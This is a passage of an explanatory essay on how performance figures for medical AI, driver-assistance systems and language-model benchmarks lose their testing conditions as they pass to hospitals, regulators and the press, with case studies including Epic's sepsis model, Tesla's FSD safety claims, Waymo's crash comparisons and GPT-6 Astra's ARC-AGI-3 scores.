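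The review has limits. Companies supplied or confirmed their statements for 157 of 203 products, and the companies that didn't respond may have had worse statements. After agreeing on definitions using 30 products, the researchers mostly had one person score each statement. They collected the statements in 2022, when 107 of the 139 products still held certificates under Europe's older and less strict rules. The statements for products certified under the new rules named the patient population somewhat more often, but there were only 32 such products.

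### The Epic sepsis model

Losing the test conditions behind a figure matters more once a hospital relies on it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in giving antibiotics can be fatal. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, offered its customers a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the model using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had published little evidence on how well it worked.

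*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis, partly because just 7% of all stays did. An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis who did not receive timely antibiotics. The model identified 183 of these patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

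The two AUCs are not fully comparable. The 0.63 measures how well the highest score during a stay, before any sepsis began, separated patients who developed it from those who didn't. When Wong and colleagues instead tested how well each score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76. So part of the apparent drop from Epic's figures depends on how the researchers turned many scores into one number. But the alerts were wrong seven times out of eight, which a hospital could not have calculated from any of the AUCs.

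Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model for their hospital, which Epic said customers should do before using it. By this account, the advertised performance depended on local tuning. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported, in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, that Epic had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

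The timing of predictions is another condition. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the original model in about 77,000 stays at Michigan. When they included predictions from the whole of each stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only those from before a doctor first ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when an infection seems likely, so much of the model's accuracy apparently came from signs that they were already worried, and they would often suspect sepsis before seeing an alert. Hospitals were buying the model to detect sepsis before anyone suspected it, and accuracy over a whole stay doesn't show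 that it can.

A poor ranking doesn't settle whether alerts help patients, however. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of Epic's sepsis warnings with 598 patients in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital. When the staff and a pharmacist could see the warnings, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, versus 3.0 hours under usual care, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The results of the trial and the Michigan studies aren't interchangeable, because the trial tested an emergency department where a pharmacist helped to act on the alerts, while the Michigan studies tested the score across a whole hospital. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would need to know which setting is more like its own.

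### Who DeepMind's kidney model learned from

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that is common among hospital patients. Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues (2019), most of them at Google's AI company DeepMind, built a model to predict it and described the results in *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*. The model gave up to 48 hours' warning of 55.8% of all episodes in hospital and 90.2% of those in which the patient later needed dialysis, with two false alerts for every correct one.

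The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and only 6.4% of them were women. The researchers reported this in the paper, and also that the model performed less well for women. Their abstract gave the number of hospital sites, 172, and described the records as covering "diverse clinical environments", but it mentioned neither the veterans nor the shortage of women. Because so few of the patients were women, the model could do badly for them with little effect on its overall performance figure.

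Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*. They rebuilt key parts of the model, trained their version on veterans, 94% of them men, and tested it on veterans and on patients at a large university hospital. Their model performed worse for women in both places. For milder kidney injury, the predicted risks for women were less well calibrated, and for more severe injury the model was worse at ranking them by risk.

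A shortage of women in the training data can't fully explain why the model's predictions were worse for women. Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by updating the model with data from the university hospital, where the numbers of men and women were more balanced. The update largely removed the gap between the sexes among that hospital's patients, but women veterans still received worse predictions than men. They may differ from men, or from other women, in ways that the records don't capture. Knowing that a model was "trained on balanced data" therefore isn't enough either, and a hospital should ask for results for women among patients like its own.

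Cao and colleagues' results confirm that the weakness in the original paper was not just a quirk of one dataset. But because they rebuilt the model, their results don't measure exactly how DeepMind's original would perform for women elsewhere.

### Missing validation and recalls

If a company sells a device without reporting any clinical test, there are no test conditions to pass on to buyers. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether such devices are recalled more often. They matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records as of November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for 182 recalls in all. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 79 came within a year of clearance.

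The researchers classified each device by whether its FDA summary reported no validation, a test on existing data, or a trial that followed new patients. After they adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls are uncommon, this odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, unlike those in the studies of press releases. If companies recalled 4% of validated devices, the estimate would imply that they recalled about 10% of otherwise similar devices with no reported validation.

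The association doesn't show that skipping validation caused the recalls. A company may have tested its device but left the results out of the summary, and the study would still count the device as unvalidated. Devices with and without reported tests may also be different kinds of product. For example, a scanner with a built-in AI feature can have a mechanical fault that no test of diagnostic accuracy would reveal, and 14 of the recalls were for physical hazards.

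The most important missing factor is probably how widely hospitals use each device. More users have more chances to discover a fault, but Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of units in use. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing these companies to launch products too quickly. An equally plausible explanation is that large companies sell more units and have better systems for finding and reporting faults. A recall can therefore be a sign of careful monitoring, and a device may have no recalls because few people use it.

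The study therefore supports treating a missing validation as a warning sign, but it can't be used to estimate how many recalls a testing requirement would prevent. That would require comparing similar devices before and after such a rule, accounting for how many were in use. A hospital that finds no validation in a device's summary can ask the manufacturer for results from patients like its own before it buys.

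## What happened when driving-safety figures reached policymakers and regulators?

Regulators of automated cars can run track tests, but they most want to know how often the cars will crash in traffic, and serious crashes are rare. They usually see a crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the exposure, the amount of driving in which those crashes happened. The rate also depends on where the driving took place, because cars go much further between crashes on highways than on city streets.

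### How a "critical reason" became a cause

Between July 2005 and December 2007, researchers for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene. They weighted this sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. NHTSA's two-page fact sheet *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%.

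NHTSA warned that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain of events and "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. Suppose a driver with worn tyres takes a badly designed bend too fast in the rain and slides off the road. A researcher who picks "too fast for the curve" as the critical reason adds this crash to the 94% assigned to drivers and nothing to the share of the vehicle or the road, although better tyres or a better bend might have prevented it. Because each crash normally gets one reason, the percentages add up to 100 and are easy to mistake for shares of the blame.

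The summary at the top of the fact sheet's first page gives the 94% figure without the caveat, which appears in the body. An official who read only the summary would have missed it.

Two years later, the caveat was missing from federal policy. Elaine Chao, then the transportation secretary, wrote in her introduction to *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), the government's guidance on automated vehicles, that human error was the major factor in 94% of fatal crashes. She argued that automated driving could save many lives by addressing this root cause. NHTSA, which had published the figure with the caveat, is part of the department she led. Chao also applied the figure to fatal crashes, although the survey covered crashes in general.

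Others used the number for different purposes. A resident of Weston, Maine, submitted the fact sheet to the state legislature with written testimony against vehicle safety inspections, arguing that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%. The 2% is poor evidence about inspections because NHTSA's researchers did not examine the vehicles in detail and mostly recorded faults visible from outside, such as bad tyres. The agency warned in the same two-page fact sheet that its figures might not represent internal faults.

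Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, replacing them would not necessarily prevent 94% of crashes, because automated cars might make mistakes that people don't. The survey also covers only drives that ended in a crash, not the far more numerous ones in which somebody noticed a hazard and braked in time. It therefore can't show whether automated cars would have done better over the same miles.

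The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reexamined the survey's case files to estimate how many of the crashes automated cars would avoid. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the researchers imagined that every vehicle was self-driving and that the sensors worked perfectly. They assumed that such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes caused solely by perception errors and the 10% in which the driver was asleep, drunk or otherwise incapacitated, or about a third of the total.

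That estimate also depends on a condition, which IIHS stated in the first paragraph of its release. Automated cars might prevent only a third of crashes "if automated systems drive too much like people". The remaining crashes include those in which a driver was speeding or following too closely, and these would still happen if cars were programmed to take the same risks. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition that includes self-driving companies, replied that IIHS was wrong to assume cars would drive this way, because developers can program them to obey traffic laws. Poor planning and decisions contributed to about 40% of the crashes, so cars that also avoided all of these might prevent up to roughly 73%.

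The coalition's reply is a good reason not to treat the one-third figure as a forecast. But IIHS had already said that the result would depend on whether companies put safety ahead of their passengers' preferences, and companies may not always do so. In *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, Tesla asked permission for its driver-assistance system to exceed the speed limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic. Tesla considers this appropriate driving, and human drivers do it too.

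### The 40% drop in Tesla crashes

In May 2016 a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, involved Autopilot, the company's package of driver-assistance features. NHTSA investigated and, when it closed the case in January 2017, reported that "the Tesla vehicles crash rate dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that steers the car within its lane. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles before and after installation and were "not limited to actual Autopilot use". Miles driven by someone who had Autosteer but never switched it on therefore counted towards the "after" rate.

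Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted the main sentence on Twitter the same day. The Verge's headline attributed the finding to "Feds" and kept the condition that Tesla had installed the feature. Bloomberg's headline, "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes", credited the drop to a system that may have been off during many of the miles.

NHTSA's figure turned out to have a bigger problem than the footnote. Quality Control Systems Corp., a research company in Maryland, asked the agency for the underlying data in February 2017. NHTSA refused because it thought publication would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm", and released the data only in November 2018, after the research company had sued. The company's *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows how the agency had reached its figure.

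NHTSA counted crashes in which an airbag deployed. Across 43,781 cars, it found 86 such crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, so the rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles. The agency needed each car's mileage at installation to divide the miles correctly into before and after. Tesla had instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it, and for many cars one or both were missing.

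| Information on mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading from after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

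The few remaining cars had other gaps in their records and hardly affect the result. In the third row, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before Autosteer but no miles, although the cars must have travelled some distance to crash. Including the three crashes in the fourth row, 18 of the 86 crashes before Autosteer were counted without any miles, which made driving before Autosteer look more dangerous than it was. For the cars in the second row, the agency ignored the miles driven between the two readings, about 59 million, which is 2.6 times as many as it counted before installation in those cars.

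By a rough calculation, leaving out the 18 crashes with no recorded miles shrinks the fall in the crash rate from 39% to 22%. If half of the 59 million uncounted miles came before installation and half after, both rates become about 0.72 crashes per million miles and the fall disappears. The even split is only an illustration, since nobody knows how those miles divide, but NHTSA's conclusion clearly depended on counting unknown miles as zero.

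Among the 5,714 cars with an exact mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla's critics may like this figure as much as its supporters liked the 40% figure, but it also needs conditions. These cars make up only 13% of the total and were not selected to represent the rest. There were so few crashes that a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 4% to 143%. The data also excluded cars scrapped after a crash before Autosteer became available, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was.

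Quality Control Systems Corp. said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. In its statistical model, cars that covered more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, the opposite of what one would expect. The records may be wrong, although cars also cover fewer miles while they are being repaired. The data therefore can't establish whether Autosteer made driving safer or more dangerous. In insurance records that the company also cites, enabling Autopilot was associated with 13% fewer collision claims but had no statistically significant effect on other claims, including injury claims.

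By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own comparison "cursory" and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer was engaged. The second point was already in the footnote in 2017.

### "10x safer"

Tesla now sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in July 2025 that a car using FSD was "10x safer", and the chair of its board repeated the claim at a shareholder meeting in November, according to Reuters (2026). Musk showed a chart at the same meeting with the claim "85% less crashes". He also said that Tesla almost felt comfortable letting people text while driving. The figure came from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, but a driver who believed it and took Musk's remark seriously might stop watching.

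Tesla got its figure of ten by comparing how far its cars travelled between crashes while using FSD or Autopilot with how far the average American vehicle travelled between crashes. For Teslas, the company counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but for other vehicles it used federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed away. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag.

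Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters' *Behind the curtain* (2026), using airbag crashes for both Teslas and other vehicles. By that measure, Teslas using the two systems travelled about three times as far between crashes as other vehicles. Two other researchers checked the result. The federal data Tesla used already included a figure for airbag crashes, so the fair comparison needed no new data.

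Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because other differences remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking, so a new car without FSD would also be safer than average.

The roads differ as well. The original figure included Autopilot, which Tesla intends for highways, where cars cover many miles with few crashes. In November 2025 the company removed Autopilot from the calculation, and its claim fell from ten times safer to seven times safer, or about 85% fewer crashes per mile. It still compared different types of crashes. If correcting that mismatch had the same effect as before, the claim would fall to a little over two times safer. FSD drivers still drive most of their miles on highways, and they can switch the system off when traffic becomes difficult,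 so the hardest driving may count as human driving.

Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Companies must report such crashes to NHTSA if the system was on within the previous 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier, the driver takes over, and the car hits another vehicle eight seconds later, the crash would count under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's. The longer period will also include some crashes that had nothing to do with the system. Outsiders can't tell how many crashes fall between the two limits, because Tesla keeps its crash data secret.

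Above all, "safer than human drivers" misdescribes the comparison, which was between humans driving with FSD's help and humans driving without it. The figure can't show how safe a Tesla would be with nobody supervising it, though buyers might reasonably think it does, given the name "Full Self-Driving".

### What Tesla told European regulators

European countries generally require approval before a company can introduce a system like FSD. Tesla applied through the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In a November 2024 letter, Tesla linked to its safety report and claimed that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads", according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). The RDW approved the system for Dutch roads in April 2026, after about 18 months of testing. It concluded that FSD can improve road safety when drivers use it correctly,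 according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026).

Soon afterwards, a Tesla policy manager asked the Swedish authorities for a similar approval and attached a set of slides. The slides included the claim that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. They also included an estimate that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries. Researchers told Reuters that this estimate assumes FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. The estimate therefore has the same faults as the first claim, and the assumption that Teslas would replace every vehicle is a further fault.

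Tesla had better evidence than this. It says it gave regulators the *Article 39* page in the same month, and it published the page in the autumn, shortly before an expected EU vote. The page compared Teslas using FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on, and it separated the results by type of road. This comparison removes most of the difference in vehicle age and counts the same kinds of collision for both groups. Tesla found 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD, depending on the road. That means cars using FSD travelled about 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between major collisions, rather than the seven times given in the Swedish slides.

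The page also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. On arterial roads, the main roads through towns, FSD had 69% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually with active safety features and 90% fewer than Teslas driven manually without them. A 90% reduction means travelling ten times as far between major collisions, so Tesla's data support a tenfold difference, but only on arterial roads and against cars without features that most new cars have.

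Near the top of the page, Tesla warned that it had not controlled for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. It said drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions, and described the results as associations rather than estimates of what FSD causes. These caveats are the right ones, but the Swedish regulators would have had to find them in a long technical document, while the figure of seven was on a slide.

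Nearly all of this driving took place in North America. In Europe, Tesla's own engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles with FSD, and the company reported no collisions due to the system's performance. That is too few miles to say much about serious crashes. A car that averaged one airbag crash per million miles, close to the rates in NHTSA's old Tesla data, would have about a 45% chance of driving 793,000 miles without one. The absence of minor collisions is more informative because they are more common, but trained drivers were ready to intervene throughout.

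Because the European mileage was so small, Tesla also compared driving behaviour as a substitute for crashes, including hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and indicator use. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined this evidence for the investigation in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They considered hard braking a reasonable but imperfect sign of danger, and honking and indicator use poor signs. All seven said the study gave no evidence for the main claim in Tesla's campaign, that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

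It is harder to establish whether the inflated figures influenced anyone's decision. The RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests on tracks and public roads. An investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency said his colleagues "look beyond headline figures". The Norwegian road authority had told Tesla drivers who wrote to it that the company had produced its numbers itself and that they were hard to relate to official accident statistics.

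The clearest sign of influence comes from Greece, where a regulator said in May that the country aimed to approve FSD and cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's.

The RDW's reply is less reassuring because the public can't see its tests. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that the authority refused to publish its results or methods, citing Tesla's trade secrets. In April the RDW announced that FSD was "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June that it was "at least as safe". The second statement is weaker because it would be true even if FSD were only as safe as the other systems. Both statements compare FSD with other driver-assistance systems, so they can't support a claim about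 how it compares with human drivers. The Norwegian authority has seen the RDW's data and has told drivers that the data show a smaller safety benefit than Tesla's website does.

By October, seven other EU countries had approved FSD, and regulators elsewhere were relying heavily on the Dutch assessment, so any condition missing from it could affect decisions across the continent. An EU meeting on bloc-wide approval has been postponed to 15 December 2026, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, notes in its *Q&A* (2026) that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. The new name makes clear that the human is still driving.

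### Crash reports without miles

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA whether it had checked Tesla's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lists the mismatched crash types, the difference in vehicle ages and the five-second limit. It adds that Tesla collects crash data automatically over the mobile network, so the count may miss crashes that destroy the car's communications equipment. Such crashes would tend to be the most severe.

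The senators took most of their criticism from Reuters but omitted Benedetti's corrected figure, which showed that Teslas still travelled about three times as far between airbag crashes when both sides of the comparison counted crashes the same way.

More generally, the senators pointed out that NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The agency cautions that it has not adjusted the reports for any measure of exposure. A company with a large fleet will therefore tend to report more crashes than a company with a small one, even if its cars are safer, and nobody can use the federal reports alone to confirm or refute a claim like Tesla's. The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, along with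 the data and methods behind any public safety claim.

NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). The agency has described its crash reporting as an early warning of defects, which was never meant to produce safety rankings. That purpose is reasonable, but it leaves the companies as the main source of crash rates for their own cars.

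### Waymo's comparison with local drivers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, makes a claim that sounds weaker than Tesla's but has much better support. In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. That means they travelled about 5.6 times as far between injury crashes. Anyone who compared only the headline numbers would conclude that Tesla's supervised system, at seven times, was safer.

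*Behind the curtain* describes how Waymo works to make human crash figures comparable with its own. The company takes human crash data from the areas where it operates and adjusts them for the types of road and neighbourhood its taxis drive through. If the taxis spend most of their time on busy city streets, the human benchmark gives those streets the most weight too. Waymo also counts the same kinds of crash for its taxis and for human drivers, such as those that injure someone or deploy an airbag. It publishes results in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers and discusses the shortcomings of its data.

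Some of the problems with Tesla's figures do not arise for Waymo. Nobody in a driverless taxi can switch the system off before a difficult junction, so the difficult miles stay in the total, and there is no dispute over whether to count crashes within five or 30 seconds of the system being switched off. But Waymo decides where and when its cars operate, so it is important to compare them with human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road.

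The 82% figure applies to the cities and roads that Waymo serves, and can't be assumed to hold in a town with different weather or streets. Waymo's taxis are also much newer than the average car, so unless the benchmark accounts for vehicle age, part of the advantage may come from the vehicle rather than the software. The figure covers injury crashes, and there isn't enough mileage for a precise comparison of fatal ones. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be normal over 270 million miles. The count also leaves out problems that cause no injuries. In their letter to NHTSA, the senators cited a report that five Waymo cars had blocked emergency workers during a shooting.

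In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a Bloomberg article that later reached Oregon's legislature as testimony, Zipper (2026) argued that the answer is not yet known. He asks whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Matching by neighbourhood and road type does not quite make trips equivalent, since two trips along the same street can differ in weather or time of day. Waymo's mileage is now more than double the total circulating when he wrote, but more miles of the same kind make the 82% figure more precise without making the comparison fairer.

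Still, unmatched differences could explain the whole 82% gap only if they made the human drivers' miles more than five times as dangerous as Waymo's, even after the adjustments for place and road, which seems unlikely. A somewhat smaller true advantage is easier to believe. Even a much smaller one would exceed the third of crashes that IIHS expected cars to avoid through better perception and sobriety alone, although IIHS counted a different set of crashes.

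Waymo compared its driverless cars with people driving on the same streets, but journalists have often left out that condition. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo claimed 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles than "the average human driver". The average American driver also uses rural roads and highways that a city taxi rarely uses, so a comparison with that driver could give a quite different result. Eight days later, another article in Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo's fleet had "reduced" injury crashes by 80%, and cited this as evidence that autonomous driving is safer than human driving. It then gave Tesla's figure of one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, which came from drivers supervising a system designed for highways, not from driverless cars in cities.

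## What lies behind a language model's benchmark score?

A carmaker can change its reported crash rate by choosing which miles to count. People who test language models have many more such choices, and can make most of them by editing a line or two of code. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same puzzle games. The two tests differed mainly in how the software around the model managed its memory.

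### The parts of a test setup

A single instruction in the prompt, the text the tester gives the model, can affect the score. FrontierCode 1.1 asks models to change code in open-source projects, and fails any change that touches a file outside the task, even a helpful one. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, discloses that the company told the model to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that a request for brevity reduced that model's stray edits, but the scores Anthropic published were obtained without that request. On the longer version of the test, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. The extra instruction could easily account for a gap of less than one point.

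A prompt may also include worked examples. In a "five-shot" test, the model sees five questions with their answers before the one it has to solve, which shows it the format and sometimes the method. Testers can also ask it to reason step by step. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024 with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, while the rival models in the chart had not. It scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the rivals.

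Most current models have a setting, often called effort, that controls how long they reason. Academic papers rarely report it, but companies often do. Higher effort costs more and usually improves results, but not always. Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort because it made more unrequested changes at higher settings. For each test in its table, OpenAI used the highest score at any effort level, so the scores may come from different settings, and a customer who picks one setting may not get all of the advertised results.

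Tools such as web search also affect a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. The software that connects a model to its tools and its task, called a harness, controls what the model can remember, how long it may work and what happens when something fails. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a coding test by 10.7 percentage points by changing only the harness.

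Testers sometimes use only part of a benchmark. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original programs did poorly on the hidden tests for those tasks. OpenAI used only the part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, that works without internet access. Both decisions are reasonable, but neither score can be compared with a score on the full benchmark.

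A model's training data may also have included the test questions or their solutions, which is called contamination. Anthropic warned that it could not rule this out for Fable 5.1 on ArXivMath, because the questions came from research abstracts posted in June 2026 and the model's training data also ran to June. One way to check for contamination is to test a model on new questions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version made from flaws found in the previous three months.

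Memory may not explain that whole drop, because some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol fell even further, from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% in runs that hit fewer of the test's limits. Astra's lead over Sol was therefore proportionally much larger on the new flaws than on the old ones, so the perfect score, if anything, understated Astra's progress.

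### Counting attempts

The same model can accurately be given very different benchmark scores, depending on how many attempts it gets at each task and how many must succeed. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it scores about 30%. With five independent attempts, it scores about 83% if one success is enough, because the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If all five must succeed, it scores 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

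Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model that fails a task once often lacks something it needs and will fail again. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved 96% within four. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a set of scientific computing tasks. On two thirds of them, a given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others will score 30% however many attempts it gets.

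The number of attempts can determine whether a test shows any difference between models. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, asks easy questions many times each. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer per question was enough. When every attempt had to be correct, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

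The appropriate way of counting depends on whether someone can easily recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can throw away four bad attempts and keep the fifth, but a company whose chatbot answers customers directly can't discard bad answers before customers see them.

### Three earlier claims and their corrections

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this ranking seemed to rely on a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. When Martínez compared the same score with those of first-time test takers, GPT-4 ranked at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, it ranked at about the 48th percentile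 overall and the 15th on the essays.

Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, reporting a score of 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4, and called it the first model to outperform human experts on that test. Gemini had produced 32 reasoned answers to each question, and the testers took the most common one if enough of the answers agreed. GPT-4's figure was for a single answer after five examples. Google's technical report also compared the models under matched conditions. With 32 answers each, Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3%, but with one answer after five examples, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. Within days, Microsoft researchers got GPT-4 to 90.1% with more elaborate prompting.

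OpenAI's o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when the company previewed it in December 2024. The research group Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, tested the public version in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch said OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. ARC Prize, which had tested the preview on another benchmark, confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. Many people learned only after the announcement that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. OpenAI's reported score is now of historical interest, since Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026.

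### How GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games and must work out the rules and the goal for itself. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the record grew long, so Sol had to work the game out again each turn. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

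ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all companies' models and lets each model choose what notes to keep. The other, the "Provider Adapter", uses OpenAI's two settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

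The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

The opening of OpenAI's announcement gives the 99.9% without mentioning a harness. A table further down compares it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A footnote explains that OpenAI changed two settings for Astra "to better match real-world performance", but not that Sol was tested without those changes. The 62.7% appears nowhere on the page, so a careful reader could learn that the setup was unusual but not how much difference it made.

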